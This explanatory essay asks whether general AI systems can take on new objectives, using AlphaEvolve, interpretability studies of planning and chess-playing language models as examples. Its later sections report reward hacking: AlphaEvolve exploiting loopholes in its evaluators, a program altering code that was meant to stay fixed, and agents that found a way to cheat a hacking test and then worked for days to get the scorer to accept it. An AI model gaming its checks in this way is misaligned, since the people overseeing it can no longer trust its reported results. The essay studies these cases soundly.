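The Sokoban network might pass in easy levels and fail in the doorway level above. It has channels for the player's own routes, so an edit might lead the player across an open room to X. In the doorway level, the player must first move a box that has no new target. The box routes that Taufeeque and colleagues describe grow between boxes and targets, so this box might not get one. But some training levels presumably required the player to move one box to reach another, so the network may clear paths through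 another mechanism that nobody has found yet.

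## Language models with search outside and planning inside

The Sokoban and maze networks each learned a single task. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can write programs, poems and chess moves, so it is a better test of whether a general system can take on a new objective. Programmers can put a search around the model and write the search's objective in ordinary code. The model may also plan internally, in which case nobody has written down the plan's objective.

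### A search over programs

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, with marks around the parts that may change, and an evaluator, which is a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
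2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to find new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, partly because it uses stronger language models.

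AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The reduction grows when a program splits a large matrix into blocks and applies the method at every level. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the new method needs about 255 million multiplications (48⁵) instead of 282 million (49⁵). Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues point out that they can't be applied to blocks in this way.

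Newer systems use similar methods on other problems. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) evolves five components of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and some of the resulting programs also worked on tasks not used in the search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with machine-checked proofs to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

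### Swapping the scorer

The objective is easy to replace because it is in the evaluator, outside the language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and setting one up usually took no more than a few hours. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system in which one file runs the loop and a separate file holds the problem's targets and an independent check of the answers. The system broke ten records for packing circles at a cost of $28.

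Changing a chess engine's objective also requires a new way to score unfinished positions. AlphaEvolve avoids this because its evaluator scores finished programs, much as the rules of chess score finished games. Its language model plays a role like AlphaZero's policy prior, but a new objective is less likely to make it outdated, because it was trained on many kinds of code and the prompt describes the new problem.

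The proposals still matter a great deal. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out roughly q·log q points. The researchers then mentioned in the prompt that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. With the same evaluator, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out roughly that many, and it eventually matched the known result. This supports Rohin Shah's argument that whatever proposes the plans does much of the selection, though here a sentence in the prompt was enough to improve the proposals.

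A literal statement of the objective can also be a poor guide for the search. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the obvious score is the number that touch. Under that score, cylinders that almost touch do no better than cylinders that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. Such a score has the same purpose as an evaluation function in chess.

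Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts worked over many months to discover the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The evaluator's code is easy to replace, but users often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they saw what the search produced.

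### Why the scorer must be cheap and exact

The search has to score every candidate. FunSearch needed each evaluation to take at most 20 minutes on one processor, and a million 20-minute evaluations would take 38 years of processor time. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate because it needs far fewer candidates and can divide the work among many machines. It can also give new programs easy tests first and drop those that fail. Tasks that need manual experiments are outside its scope.

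The scorer also has to be exact, because a search for high scores will find errors in the scoring as well as good solutions. In the matrix problem, a set of numbers that is almost right doesn't give a valid way to multiply matrices. The evaluator therefore rounded each number to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the result.

Running a program can't settle some claims. An evaluator can test a construction on many prime numbers, but not on all of them. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it. Georgiev and colleagues used both. For one three-dimensional construction, other AI systems wrote a proof and turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proof of a four-dimensional construction was too difficult for this, so the researchers checked it by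 hand.

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points. The search may find a function that is positive at all those points and negative between them.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two cases in detail. The programs chose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited memory. In the first case, the evaluator didn't check whether a program's selection matched the memory limit, and the search found a program that exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and tested them again. In the second case, a program changed code that was supposed to stay fixed. The software didn't enforce the marks around the editable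 part, and the standard prompt didn't mention them.

One false score can also spoil the rest of a search, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose a database holds nine valid programs with a score of 1 and a flawed one with a score of 10, and the system picks parents in proportion to their scores. It will pick the flawed program 53% of the time. After five of its offspring inherit the flaw, the system will pick flawed programs 87% of the time. The paper's remedy is to have a separate AI agent inspect each program that passes and bar any suspected of cheating from becoming parents.

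The end of the game could correct KataGo's scores, but AlphaEvolve has no later result to correct its evaluator. More search therefore only makes AlphaEvolve more likely to find flaws in the evaluator.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. Anthropic researchers gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote without much forethought and chose a rhyme only near the end of the line.

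They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether these features mattered, they changed them:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line so that it led to "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green". This worked only at the line break.
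- In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line. It ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

In one of the successful examples, the first line ended in "light", and the new second line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it no longer rhymes with the first. The edit changed the word the model was writing towards, but not the model's standard for a good poem, and the rest of the model produced a line that led to the new word. Similarly, the false cheese location in the maze network sent the mouse to a new place without changing what attracted it.

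The study also provides only limited evidence of search. The model had two candidate words available at once, but Lindsey and colleagues don't show that it worked out a line for each and compared the lines. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

*What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that similar edits worked in all of them. It also tested simple questions where the answer determines an earlier word. A model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first, and the researchers could influence this word by changing the planned answer.

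### The same game with both kinds of search

Board games allow a closer comparison of search outside a model with search inside it. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each. It learned these estimates from Stockfish. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so it serves as a world model.

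For the outside search, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search and called the model at each new position:

| Player | Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the model alone | none | 2,923 |
| the model with outside search | 100 | 2,988 |
| the model with outside search | 500 | 3,131 |
| the model with outside search | 2,000 | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level in the test | | 3,474 |

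The ratings are rough because the researchers based them on Stockfish's results in fast games, and the model with search is too slow to play those.

For the inside search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on search trees written out as text. In a single response, the model writes the promising moves, the resulting positions and their scores, passes the scores back up the tree as in minimax, and names its chosen move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of about 6,000 positions. It played better with larger trees, although the largest tested covered four moves at each of two levels, or at most 20 future positions.

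These two designs would respond differently to a new objective. With the outside search, a programmer could replace the model's scores with those of another evaluator. The policy prior would then change too, because Schultz and colleagues compute it from the scores and reserve a small share for all legal moves. This avoids the main delay AlphaZero would have. The world model would probably remain usable, since it gave the correct next position 99.6% of the time even on random boards that would never occur in a game.

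The inside search has no scoring function that a programmer could swap, but its scores appear in the text. A programmer could overwrite them as the model writes and see whether the final move changes to match. If it does, the model is using the written search to choose its move, and that search could serve another objective. If the model still chooses the winning move, it is probably evaluating the position directly and ignoring the written scores. Either method would have worked in training, because the written scores and the direct evaluation nearly always agreed.

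### What a prompt changes

Most users give a language model a new task by typing a request, without retraining the model or changing its search or scores. This is good evidence that general systems can be redirected, a view that one commenter on John Wentworth's proposal defended against the example of Stockfish. KataGo accepts a new komi in much the same way, but a prompt can describe a far wider range of tasks.

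Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the middle layers contained similar features for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers suppressed these and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.

Here the model represented the requested task separately from the word and the language, and that representation could be replaced. But the edit had to make the features six times as active as they are in a real request for a synonym. Finding a synonym also takes very little planning. A task that takes hours may depend on many such features, as well as on habits that the prompt doesn't control.

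A prompt may also be more like a job than a goal. The man in Wentworth's example presumably did each job for reasons of his own. Training likewise gives a language model tendencies that persist whatever the prompt, and these may determine how it treats the request.

### Agents that worked on the scorer

Recent tests of AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, show that they don't always pursue the stated task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates incidents on two scales in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The first measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, which excludes simple misunderstandings. The second measures how much the agent did to avoid detection.

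A larger case occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

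In the July test, the agents themselves directed a long effort at the scorer and kept returning to it. By the behavioural standard Nate Soares proposed for wanting, they wanted to pass the scorer's checks, at least for the length of the test. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can find a loophole without any part of the system aiming at it. A language model inside it may propose a flawed program by accident, and the database keeps the program because it scores well.

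Training may be the cause. If automatic scorers reward a model for its answers over many tasks, it may learn to work towards whatever the scorer accepts, and keep doing so when a new prompt changes the task. The prompt might also be at fault, if the agents took it as a request for a high score by any means. Or the agents may have a set of useful habits, such as studying how their work will be checked, and no general goal. Their behaviour in a single test can't show which explanation is right.

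Researchers could learn more by changing the prompt and the scorer separately. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts lists of any length, but the agent can see that the scorer tests only lists of up to ten items. An agent that pursues the stated task should write the same program it would write for a thorough scorer, while one that pursues the score might write a program that fails on longer lists.

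The researchers could then add a sentence to the prompt saying that the scorer is incomplete and that they want only a correct program. If the agent then wrote a correct program, the first prompt had probably not specified the task fully enough, and a better prompt could redirect the agent. If it still wrote only what the scorer checked, something other than the prompt would be setting its objective.
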